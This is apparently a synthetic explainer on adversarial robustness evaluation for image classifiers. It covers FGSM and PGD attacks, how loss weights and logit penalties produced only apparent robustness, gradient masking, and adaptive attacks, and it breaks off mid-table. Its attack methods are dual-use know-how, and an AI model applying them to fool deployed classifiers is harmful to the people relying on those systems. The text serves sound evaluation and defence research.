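# Loss weights and apparent adversarial robustness: when a model only seems to resist attack

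## Weighted losses, attacks and what an attack result shows

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to mislead it. Researchers usually measure it with an attack, an algorithm that searches for harmful alterations, and count the inputs that the model still gets right. This count depends on the quality of the search as well as on the model, so a poor search can make a fragile model look robust.

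Training on several losses at once can lead to this misreading. A loss is a number that grows as a model's output gets worse, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. A driving system may have one loss for labelling the objects in a street scene and another for estimating their distance. Other models have one loss for accuracy on ordinary inputs and another for resistance to altered ones. The designers multiply each loss by a number, its loss weight, and train on the sum. From 2018 onwards, researchers found models in which the choice of weights had produced only apparent robustness. These models resisted one attack, but a different attack that obeyed the same limits defeated them.

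### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an image classifier's answer about a photograph by shifting each pixel by the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, a change too small for a person to see.

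The change must be limited because otherwise an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers call the largest permitted change the perturbation budget, written ε, and measure it in a stated norm. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, while under the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs may not exceed ε. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a named attack with that budget.

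A robust accuracy means very little without its attack budget, because the gap between two networks can change greatly with the budget. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, attacked a set of face-recognition networks, some of which had defences against reconstruction of their training photographs. At the usual budget of ε = 0.031, about 8/255 of the pixel range, every network had a robust accuracy at or near 0%. At ε = 0.0005, an undefended network had a robust accuracy of 89.9%, while the same architecture with one of the privacy defences had 0.0%. At ε = 0.00001, the figures were 96.0% and 86.7%.

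Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest of these, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to x. The attacker keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear function, this is the best possible move under an L∞ budget. Each pixel contributes its coefficient times its change, so the total is largest when every pixel moves to its limit in the direction of its coefficient's sign. If there are n pixels and the coefficients have average magnitude m, the output moves by εmn. With thousands of pixels, changes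 too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π projects the result back into the budget if a step leaves it. The attacker commonly starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times. For other norms, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the direction that increases the loss fastest for a step of fixed length, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes. Under L2, that direction is the gradient divided by its L2 norm.

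The extra steps measurably lower accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a single network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

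### Training on a weighted sum

That network already had some protection, because Mądry and colleagues had used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made during training. They wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the budget permits, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted change δ that most harms the current model. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ so that even this change does little harm. *Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, still treats this as the usual formulation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice PGD or another attack approximates the maximum.

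The quality of the stand-in affects robustness. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks fitted those examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

In early work on adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted loss, α times the loss on the clean input plus (1 − α) times the loss on its FGSM version. They set α to 0.5 in every experiment because this initial guess worked well enough that they didn't try other values. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Given what Mądry and colleagues later saw, the 17.9% is best read as a result about FGSM only.

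Both this loss and the loss of a driving system with several tasks have the same general form:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … = Σ wᵢLᵢ

Each Lᵢ is one loss and each wᵢ is its weight. In multi-task learning, the main task is the one whose robustness is being measured, and an auxiliary task is one trained alongside it. The tasks typically share most of the network and differ only in their final layers, so changing one loss weight alters the parameters they share.

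### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose an attack fails on 60 of 100 test images. For each of the other 40, the attacker has found an altered image that the model gets wrong. For each of the 60, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one, and the attack result doesn't show which. The model's accuracy under the worst possible attack could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

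Any attack result is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) stressed in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that such a bound can be arbitrarily loose. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8% were all true upper bounds, but 45.8% was the most informative because it was the tightest.

A certified method approaches the same quantity from below. It proves mathematically, for a given input, that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and carry such a proof is a lower bound, and a later attack cannot overturn it if the proof is right. So, for one model and one budget,

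certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

Certificates would settle most disputes over particular defences if they were easy to obtain. Mosbach and colleagues noted that the lower bounds are usually too small to be useful unless the model is trained to raise them, and this extra training may interfere with the defence being examined. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, added that even a good certificate covers only the specific inputs it was computed for and guarantees nothing about other inputs. They preferred provable methods where available, but judged that the best defences without proofs often had far better estimated robustness. Most claims about robustness therefore rest on upper bounds.

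Testers can tighten an upper bound on robust accuracy by combining attacks input by input, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on 30 out of 100 images and a second attack fools it on a different 30. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but combining them gives 40%. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks proposed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), uses this rule.

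Implementations of the same attack can differ in strength. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argued that many tests still relied on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under common conditions.

### Two ways a weight can change the measured result

A loss weight can move a robustness figure in two quite different ways.

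Training with more weight on one loss leads to different parameters. The new model may have fewer adversarial examples within the budget, or it may have just as many in places where the usual attacks have trouble finding them.

A loss weight can also change the attack. An attacker needs a loss to maximise, and for a model with several tasks the training loss is an obvious candidate. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) defined a multi-task attack as the search for a permitted change that maximises the same weighted sum of losses that the model was trained on. They defined a single-task attack as one that maximises the loss of one chosen task, and expected it to harm that task more because the attacker can ignore the other tasks. In a multi-task attack, changing the weights also changes the search direction, even if the model stays the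 same.

A small example isolates this second effect. The input has two coordinates, and both task losses are linear in it, so each gradient is constant. The gradients are g₁ = (1, 1) for task 1, the main task, and g₂ = (−4, 0.5) for task 2. The attacker takes one sign step with an L∞ budget of ε.

With equal weights of 0.5, the combined gradient is (−1.5, 0.75), and its signs give the step (−ε, +ε). Loss 2 changes by 4ε + 0.5ε = 4.5ε, but loss 1 changes by −ε + ε = 0, so task 1 would appear unharmed. An attack on task 1 alone, or a combined attack with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, takes the step (+ε, +ε) and raises loss 1 by 2ε.

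| Attack weights (task 1, task 2) | Combined gradient | Step | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | (−1.5, 0.75) | (−ε, +ε) | 0 | +4.5ε |
| 0.9, 0.1 | (0.5, 0.95) | (+ε, +ε) | +2ε | −3.5ε |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (+ε, +ε) | +2ε | −3.5ε |

The model is the same in every row. Task 2 has the steeper gradient along the first coordinate, so with equal weights it determines the attack's direction there. Task 1 determines the direction once its weight is more than four times task 2's, or above 0.8 if the weights add up to 1. When task 1's weight is 0.79, the attack still leaves loss 1 unchanged, but at 0.81 it damages task 1 as much as the budget allows.

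More computation would not help the attacker who weights the losses equally. Because the losses are linear, the sign step already reaches the exact maximum of the combined loss, and PGD with a thousand steps and a hundred restarts would end at the same corner. The problem is the choice of loss, which Tramèr and colleagues identified as a common fault in tests of defences. They called an attack loss inconsistent when a higher value does not reliably mean a stronger attack, so that even a perfect optimiser may fail to find an adversarial example. The equally weighted sum is a reasonable loss for raising the combined error, but it is inconsistent for measuring the robustness of task 1.

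Only the ratio of the weights has this effect on the attack. Multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant c multiplies its gradient by c, and sign(c · g) = sign(g). Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 1, or 50 and 50 all produce the same step. The same holds under an L2 budget, where the attacker divides the gradient by its length and the constant cancels. (Computers do break this rule when gradients become so small that they round to zero.)

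The two effects are easy to confuse in an experiment. Suppose a researcher trains ten models, each with a different weight on an auxiliary task, and attacks each one through its own training loss. If robust accuracy on the main task rises with the auxiliary weight, the models may be getting more robust, or the attacks may be directing more of their perturbation budget at the auxiliary task. Attacking all ten models through the main-task loss rules out the second explanation. The attack could still work better on some models than on others, depending on their gradients.

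### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are of little use to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, if a model rounds its input before processing it, its output is constant almost everywhere. The gradient is therefore almost always zero, which gives FGSM no direction in which to perturb the input. A perturbation well within the attack budget may still change the output.

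*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues built attacks to get around these obstacles and broke six of the seven completely, cutting their accuracy to 9% or less, and the seventh in part.

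They also listed five symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps with fresh gradients ought to do at least as well as one large step.
- A black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, beats a gradient attack with full access. An attacker with full access could always have run the black-box attack too.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs. Such an attacker could swap in an image of another class.
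- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

These symptoms appear in published work. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that in the original tests of the Sabre defence, accuracy was higher under 100 iterations of PGD than under a single step of FGSM. In an older case, Mądry and colleagues pointed to a paper that had tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy that high is impossible with such a large budget, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then beat guessing.

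The absence of all five symptoms proves less than many authors assumed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the symptoms. They trained networks adversarially on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 4/255. Under 10 steps of PGD, a network scored 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with one version of it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

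The symptoms can also appear without masking. In the two-task example, both gradients are exact, but the equally weighted attack never harms task 1, however large the budget. Half of all random points in the permitted square raise loss 1 when the attack does not, and a black-box search aimed at loss 1 would also beat the attack. The symptoms show that an attack is weaker than it could be, but the tester still has to find out whether the model's gradients or the attacker's loss is the cause.

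### Adaptive attacks

For this reason researchers put most trust in adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Carlini and colleagues advised the inventors of a defence to ask "what attack could possibly defeat this defense?" and then to try it. They think running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because people tuned those settings against earlier defences. For example, an adaptive attacker averages over any noise the defence adds, and replaces a step that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

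By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some adaptive test, but the tests were often still too weak. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to substantially below what its paper claimed. Their attacks used no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, usually taking ordinary gradient steps on a better-chosen loss. They concluded that no fixed attack strategy would have worked on every defence, so passing an automatic test such as AutoAttack is limited evidence of robustness.

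They also advised attackers to leave extra terms out of the attack loss unless the attack needs them. For a model with several tasks, this means starting with the loss of the task whose robustness is being tested, and adding an auxiliary loss only if it makes the attack on that task stronger.

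## Logit penalties and mixed attack losses that misled PGD, 2018–2019

Adversarial training is slow because every training step includes an attack. With k steps of PGD per attack, training takes roughly k times as long. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed adding one weighted term to the training loss. One version was meant to strengthen adversarial training, and two faster versions were meant to replace it. The reported gains were large, but within months two other groups showed that most of them disappeared when the attacker ran PGD for longer or from more starting points.

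### Three penalties on the logits

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers usually train the classifier with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. This loss keeps falling as the true class's logit rises further above the others. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) proved in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* that the loss has no minimum at finite logits if the network is flexible enough to output any logits.

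All three penalties counteract this growth. In the notation used here, f(x) is the vector of logits, x̃ᵢ is an adversarial version of the training image xᵢ, and m is the number of images in a training batch. J is the classification loss of adversarial training, and J_clean is the classification loss on unaltered images.

- Adversarial logit pairing: J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖²
- Clean logit pairing: J_clean + λ · (2/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊ₘ⸝₂)‖², with i running from 1 to m/2
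- Logit squeezing: J_clean + (λ/2) · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ)‖²

In each formula, λ is the loss weight and ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. Kannan and colleagues described logit squeezing only in words, so its formula here follows Kanai and colleagues.

Adversarial logit pairing penalises any difference between a network's logits for an image and for its adversarial version. (TRADES, a 2019 training method, has a similar term that compares output probabilities instead.) Clean logit pairing compares two randomly chosen images, usually of different classes. Kannan and colleagues included it as a control, to measure how much of the benefit came from pairing an image with its own adversarial version. To their surprise, it gave high accuracy under PGD by itself. They guessed that it worked by making the logits smaller, and tested this by penalising the logits' size directly, which gave even better results on MNIST.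 Clean logit pairing and the size penalty, which both need little computation, also added random Gaussian noise to the training images.

Adversarial logit pairing contains logit squeezing, as Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, showed by expanding the square:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖²

The first and last terms are squeezing penalties on the two sets of logits, and only the middle term pairs them. On CIFAR-10, the logits had a variance of 8.31 after ordinary adversarial training and 4.02 with the pairing term added.

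Small logits alone do not make a network robust. Dividing every logit by ten cuts the squeezing penalty a hundredfold, but the largest logit remains the largest for every input, so the network gives the same answers and has the same adversarial examples. Training with the penalty may also change the network in more useful ways, but only an attack or a proof can establish whether it does.

### The reported gains and the first re-test

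On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks, which try to make the model choose a specific wrong class. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ran for at most ten steps. The best earlier defence had a robust accuracy of 1.5%. Their own adversarial training, on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, reached 3.9%, and adding the pairing penalty raised this to 27.9%.

The gains on smaller images were more modest. Adversarial logit pairing raised robust accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST, and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Without generating adversarial examples in training, logit squeezing reached 86.4% on MNIST and clean logit pairing reached 39.1% on SVHN. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might do better.

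Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model released by the method's inventors. The released test code ran 20 steps of PGD by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps at the same budget of 16/255. The model classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen class. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy was 0.1%. The attack needed more steps than it did on an undefended network, but accuracy fell to near 0% on both.

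The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different models. The inventors accepted the 0.6% result for the released model, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach and colleagues also objected that the released model's classification loss used only clean images, whereas the inventors mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training.

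Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the loss itself. Unlike min-max adversarial training, adversarial logit pairing kept a classification loss on clean images, and its ImageNet training examples came from targeted attacks. Pushing an image towards one particular wrong class generally raises the true class's loss by less than an attacker could, so the network trains on weaker examples.

### Step size, step count and restarts

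Mosbach and colleagues tested all three penalties on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained their own models for clean logit pairing and logit squeezing because the inventors had released none. On MNIST they set the penalty weight λ to 0.5 for these two methods and 1.0 for adversarial logit pairing. On CIFAR-10 they halved these to 0.25 and 0.5. On Tiny ImageNet they used 0.25 for clean pairing, 0.05 for squeezing and 0.5 for adversarial pairing. Each test used 1,000 randomly drawn images. The L∞ budget, on the 0–255 pixel scale, was 76.5 for MNIST and 16 for the other two datasets.

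They first searched over PGD's step size and number of steps. The usual MNIST setting was 40 steps of 2.55, but more and larger steps made the attack much stronger, so they settled on 200 steps of 50. A step of 50 is about two-thirds of the maximum allowed perturbation, so the attack can cross the permitted region in a few steps. They then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every run failed.

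The table gives their MNIST results as percentages of images classified correctly. "Half adversarial" means that half of the images used to compute the classification loss were adversarial. SPSA is an attack that does not use the model's exact gradients.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | PGD, 200 steps of 50, 1 start | PGD, 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
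| Ordinary | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 44.8 |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 54.1 |
| Clean classification loss + adversarial logit pairing | 98.5 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| Half adversarial | 99.1 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Half adversarial + adversarial logit pairing | 98.3 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| Fully adversarial | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
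| Fully adversarial + adversarial logit pairing | 98.4 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 | 95.7 |

Changing the attack's step size and step count reduced the apparent robustness of logit squeezing by about 32 percentage points, and adding restarts reduced it by another 34. Adversarially trained networks lost only about 7 points in total.

The penalties that take little compute did no better on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of logit squeezing fell from 27.0% under 10 steps of PGD to 1.7% under 400 steps from 100 starting points, and that of clean logit pairing fell from 2.8% to 0.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, both methods fell from around 12% to below 1%.

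### The distorted loss surface

To see why PGD had failed, Mosbach and colleagues took individual test images and plotted how the loss changed as they moved away in two random directions. Around many images, the penalised networks had a bumpy loss surface with many local maxima, points where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby. PGD follows accurate gradients towards a nearby maximum and stays there, even if the loss at that point is too low for the image to be misclassified. Engstrom and colleagues had seen similar bumps around some images in the ImageNet model.

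With ten classes, an attack is certain to succeed once the loss exceeds −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. The true class then has a probability below 0.1, and the other nine share more than 0.9, so at least one of them must score higher. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of 10,000 PGD runs on single images. For some images, only a small fraction of the starting points led to a loss above this threshold.

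Using many restarts can matter when few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If one in a thousand does, a single run has a 0.1% chance of finding an adversarial example, 100 runs have about a 9.5% chance, and 10,000 runs are almost certain to succeed. A tester who stopped at 100 would usually record the image as robust.

A different kind of attack did not necessarily reveal the problem. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at many random points near the current image. Testers often use it to check for gradient masking because it works even when the true gradient is missing or useless. Under SPSA, accuracy was 54.1% for logit squeezing and 44.8% for clean logit pairing, well above the accuracy under a single run of the better-tuned PGD. Kanai and colleagues pointed out that SPSA still follows an approximate gradient, so masking may still mislead it. When the loss surface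 is bumpy, a good estimate of the gradient leads to the same poor local maxima as the gradient itself.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which does not estimate gradients, was more successful. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it helps the attack. With one run per image and a limit of 20,000 queries to the network, it reduced the accuracy of the same MNIST models to 2.6% for logit squeezing and 6.1% for clean logit pairing, about as low as with 10,000 restarts of PGD. Two other attacks without access to the gradient did much worse against logit squeezing, with Bandits leaving accuracy at 37.3% and SignHunter at 65.7%.

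Square Attack was not always the strongest attack either. It left the CIFAR-10 logit-squeezing model with 7.2% robust accuracy, while PGD with 100 restarts had reduced it to 1.7%.

### The gains that partly survived

Adversarial logit pairing was far more robust on MNIST. The network that combined it with a clean classification loss kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, compared with 88.2% and 88.0% for the two forms of adversarial training. With only 1,000 test images, differences this small could easily be chance, but the method was clearly comparable to adversarial training. Its penalty also used adversarial images during training. The other two penalties use none, so their losses don't directly reward correct classification of the worst-case image within the perturbation budget.

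The weak attack also made the penalty appear to improve fully adversarial training. Adding it raised MNIST accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6% under the usual PGD settings, but lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7% with 10,000 restarts.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing with a clean classification loss kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best adversarially trained network without the penalty. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of a model from the method's inventors fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding the penalty to fully adversarial training on that dataset raised robust accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the penalty might add some robustness to adversarial training, but they couldn't rule out that the gains came from a distorted loss surface.

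Summers and Dinneen found evidence for both explanations. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, adversarial training kept 45.2% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, and adversarial logit pairing kept 48.3%. Under SPSA the figures were 45.4% and 46.1%, so the advantage shrank from 3.1 points to 0.7. They inferred that the penalty partly masked gradients, which even 1,000 PGD steps had not revealed. They also thought some of the gain was real, though a 0.7-point gap on the 1,000 images in their SPSA test is weak evidence.

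Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) defended logit squeezing in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, where they combined a large squeezing weight with noise on CIFAR-10. One of their networks scored 52.3% under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy was still 49.9% with nine random restarts, but 1,000 steps reduced it to 40.9%, erasing the advantage. The network had shown few signs of trouble before this. An attack with an unlimited budget reduced its accuracy to zero, as it should, and the loss surfaces around eight test images looked smooth.

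Kanai and colleagues made a stronger case by running Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 8/255. Logit squeezing raised robust accuracy from 0.3% to 20.1% on one architecture and from 0.2% to 30.2% on a wider one. They concluded that logit penalties do more than mask gradients. The results are good evidence of some protection at that budget, which was half the budget Mosbach and colleagues used. The exact figures are less certain, because the attack had only 5,000 queries and the main experiments did not include PGD with many restarts. In adversarially trained networks, logit squeezing added 0.9 points on the first architecture and nothing on the second.

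### Tests that varied λ alone

Most of these comparisons are between a network with a penalty and one without it, at a single value of λ. They show that the penalty can produce apparent robustness, but not how the effect depends on λ.

Kannan and colleagues varied the weights of clean logit pairing and logit squeezing on MNIST, but measured the results only with the usual PGD settings. For adversarial logit pairing, they found that weights from roughly 0.2 to 1 worked about equally well on MNIST, and that weights above 2 brought no benefit on SVHN.

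Shafahi and colleagues published the clearest set of figures. The MNIST networks below all had the same level of training noise and the same number of training steps, and differed only in the squeezing weight. The attack was 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3. (Their penalty used the length of a whole batch's logits without squaring it, so these weights are not on the same scale as λ above.)

| Squeezing weight | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
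|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 78.2% |
| 10 | 12.9% | 9.4% |

Changing only the weight changed measured robustness by 68 points, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy until training broke down at a weight of 10. The effect also depended on the noise, since a network with a weight of 2 and no noise scored 0.0% under attack. But 40-step PGD is the kind of test that gave 70.6% for the logit-squeezing network whose accuracy later fell to 5.0%. Much of the rise in the table may therefore have occurred because adversarial examples became harder to find with PGD.

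Two other groups varied the weight under somewhat different attacks. Summers and Dinneen added logit squeezing to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 10 steps of PGD. Accuracy rose and then fell as the weight increased, and the best setting achieved slightly more than half the gain from adversarial logit pairing. Kanai and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255 and found almost no robustness in networks whose logit vectors had an average length above about seven. They also tuned λ separately for Square Attack but reported only the best setting.

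None of these groups published a curve of robust accuracy as a function of λ under many restarts or a strong gradient-free attack. No one has measured how much of the weight's effect is real robustness.

### Training against several kinds of perturbation

A weighted loss can also combine several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, wanted networks that would resist L∞, L2 and L1 changes at once. (The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels.) For every training image x with label y, they ran one attack of each type. If Aᵢ(x) is the example that attack i produces and n is the number of attacks, their two training losses were:

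- average: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(Aᵢ(x)), y)
- maximum: maxᵢ L(f(Aᵢ(x)), y)

The average gives every attack the same weight. The maximum gives all the weight to whichever attack does the most harm to that image.

They trained MNIST networks with budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. They tested the networks with both gradient attacks and decision-based attacks, which use only the model's predicted class. The "all attacks" columns combine every attack of that type, image by image. The L1 gradient attack is SLIDE, a variant of PGD they designed for this norm.

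| Trained on | L1, SLIDE only | L1, all attacks | L2, PGD only | L2, all attacks | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 66.9% | 12.1% | 78.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 78.6% | 78.5% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 70.4% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Average of all three | 66.3% | 53.9% | 77.7% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Maximum of all three | 72.1% | 62.6% | 75.7% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

When tested with PGD alone, the network trained on L∞ changes appeared to resist L2 changes better than the network trained on L2 changes, scoring 78.1% compared with 74.7%. Under all the L2 attacks, the L∞-trained network's score fell to 11.3%, while the L2-trained network still scored 71.8%.

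Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the first layer of the L∞-trained network, which had learned filters whose output is zero until a pixel's brightness passes 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most MNIST pixels are black (exactly 0), so an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't activate the filters there. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise 16 black pixels to 0.5, since √(16 × 0.5²) = 2, and activate many of them. But PGD, unlike decision-based attacks, needs gradients to find which pixels to raise, and the filters have a gradient of zero below the threshold.

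This masking comes from a loss that is flat and then jumps, unlike the bumpy surfaces of the logit penalties. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an L∞-trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues with an L2 budget of 2. PGD with 100 restarts left its accuracy at 59.8%, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

The networks trained on all three types learned the same thresholds, even though L1 and L2 attacks were part of their training. Training can reduce the adversarial loss by making PGD fail as well as by removing adversarial examples. The L∞-trained network had a lower loss on gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the networks trained specifically against them, but the specialised networks were much more robust to other attacks.

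The networks trained only on L1 or only on L2 appeared genuinely robust to their own type of change, since adding decision-based attacks barely lowered their accuracy. The two mixed networks also had some real robustness, with about 50% accuracy against all three types together. This was far better than any specialised network, but well below the accuracy measured with gradient attacks alone.

There was no such masking on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on L∞ and L1 changes with budgets of 4/255 and 2000/255. The network trained on the maximum loss was 65.7% accurate against L∞ changes, 62.5% against L1 changes and 61.1% against both together. Networks trained on only one type were 71.0% (L∞) and 66.2% (L1) accurate against their own type. Gradient attacks were stronger than the decision-based one, as expected when gradients are useful, so the drop of about four or five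 points looks like a real consequence of resisting both types. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In a simple two-class problem, any classifier's accuracies under suitable L∞ and L1 attacks add up to at most 100%.

Tramèr and Boneh either weighted the attacks equally or put all the weight on the worst one, and did not try weights in between. Both schemes led to masking on MNIST. As remedies, they suggested training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several perturbation types, but either would take a lot of computation.

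## Attack losses whose terms pull against each other, 2020–2023

In the two-task example, the loss with the steeper gradient turned the attack away from the main task. This can also happen when a model has only one task, because the usual attack losses are sums. One term rises as the true class's score falls, and another rises as a wrong class's score grows. Ma, Huang and colleagues (*Imbalanced Gradients*, 2020) found that, against some defences, an attack that followed both terms was weaker than one that followed a single term.

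### How the larger gradient misleads the attack

The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

L = z_max − z_y

It is positive exactly when the model gets the input wrong. An attacker who could find its highest value within the perturbation budget would therefore never miss an adversarial example. But PGD only follows the local gradient, which is the sum of two parts:

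∇L = ∇z_max + ∇(−z_y)

If the two parts point in opposite directions, the larger one decides where the attack goes.

Ma and colleagues illustrated this by drawing the logits as curves over a single input x, which starts at 0 and may move anywhere between −2 and +2. The made-up numbers below follow the same pattern, with straight lines between neighbouring columns.

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
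| True-class logit, z_y | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Wrong-class logit, z_max | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Margin loss | +1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

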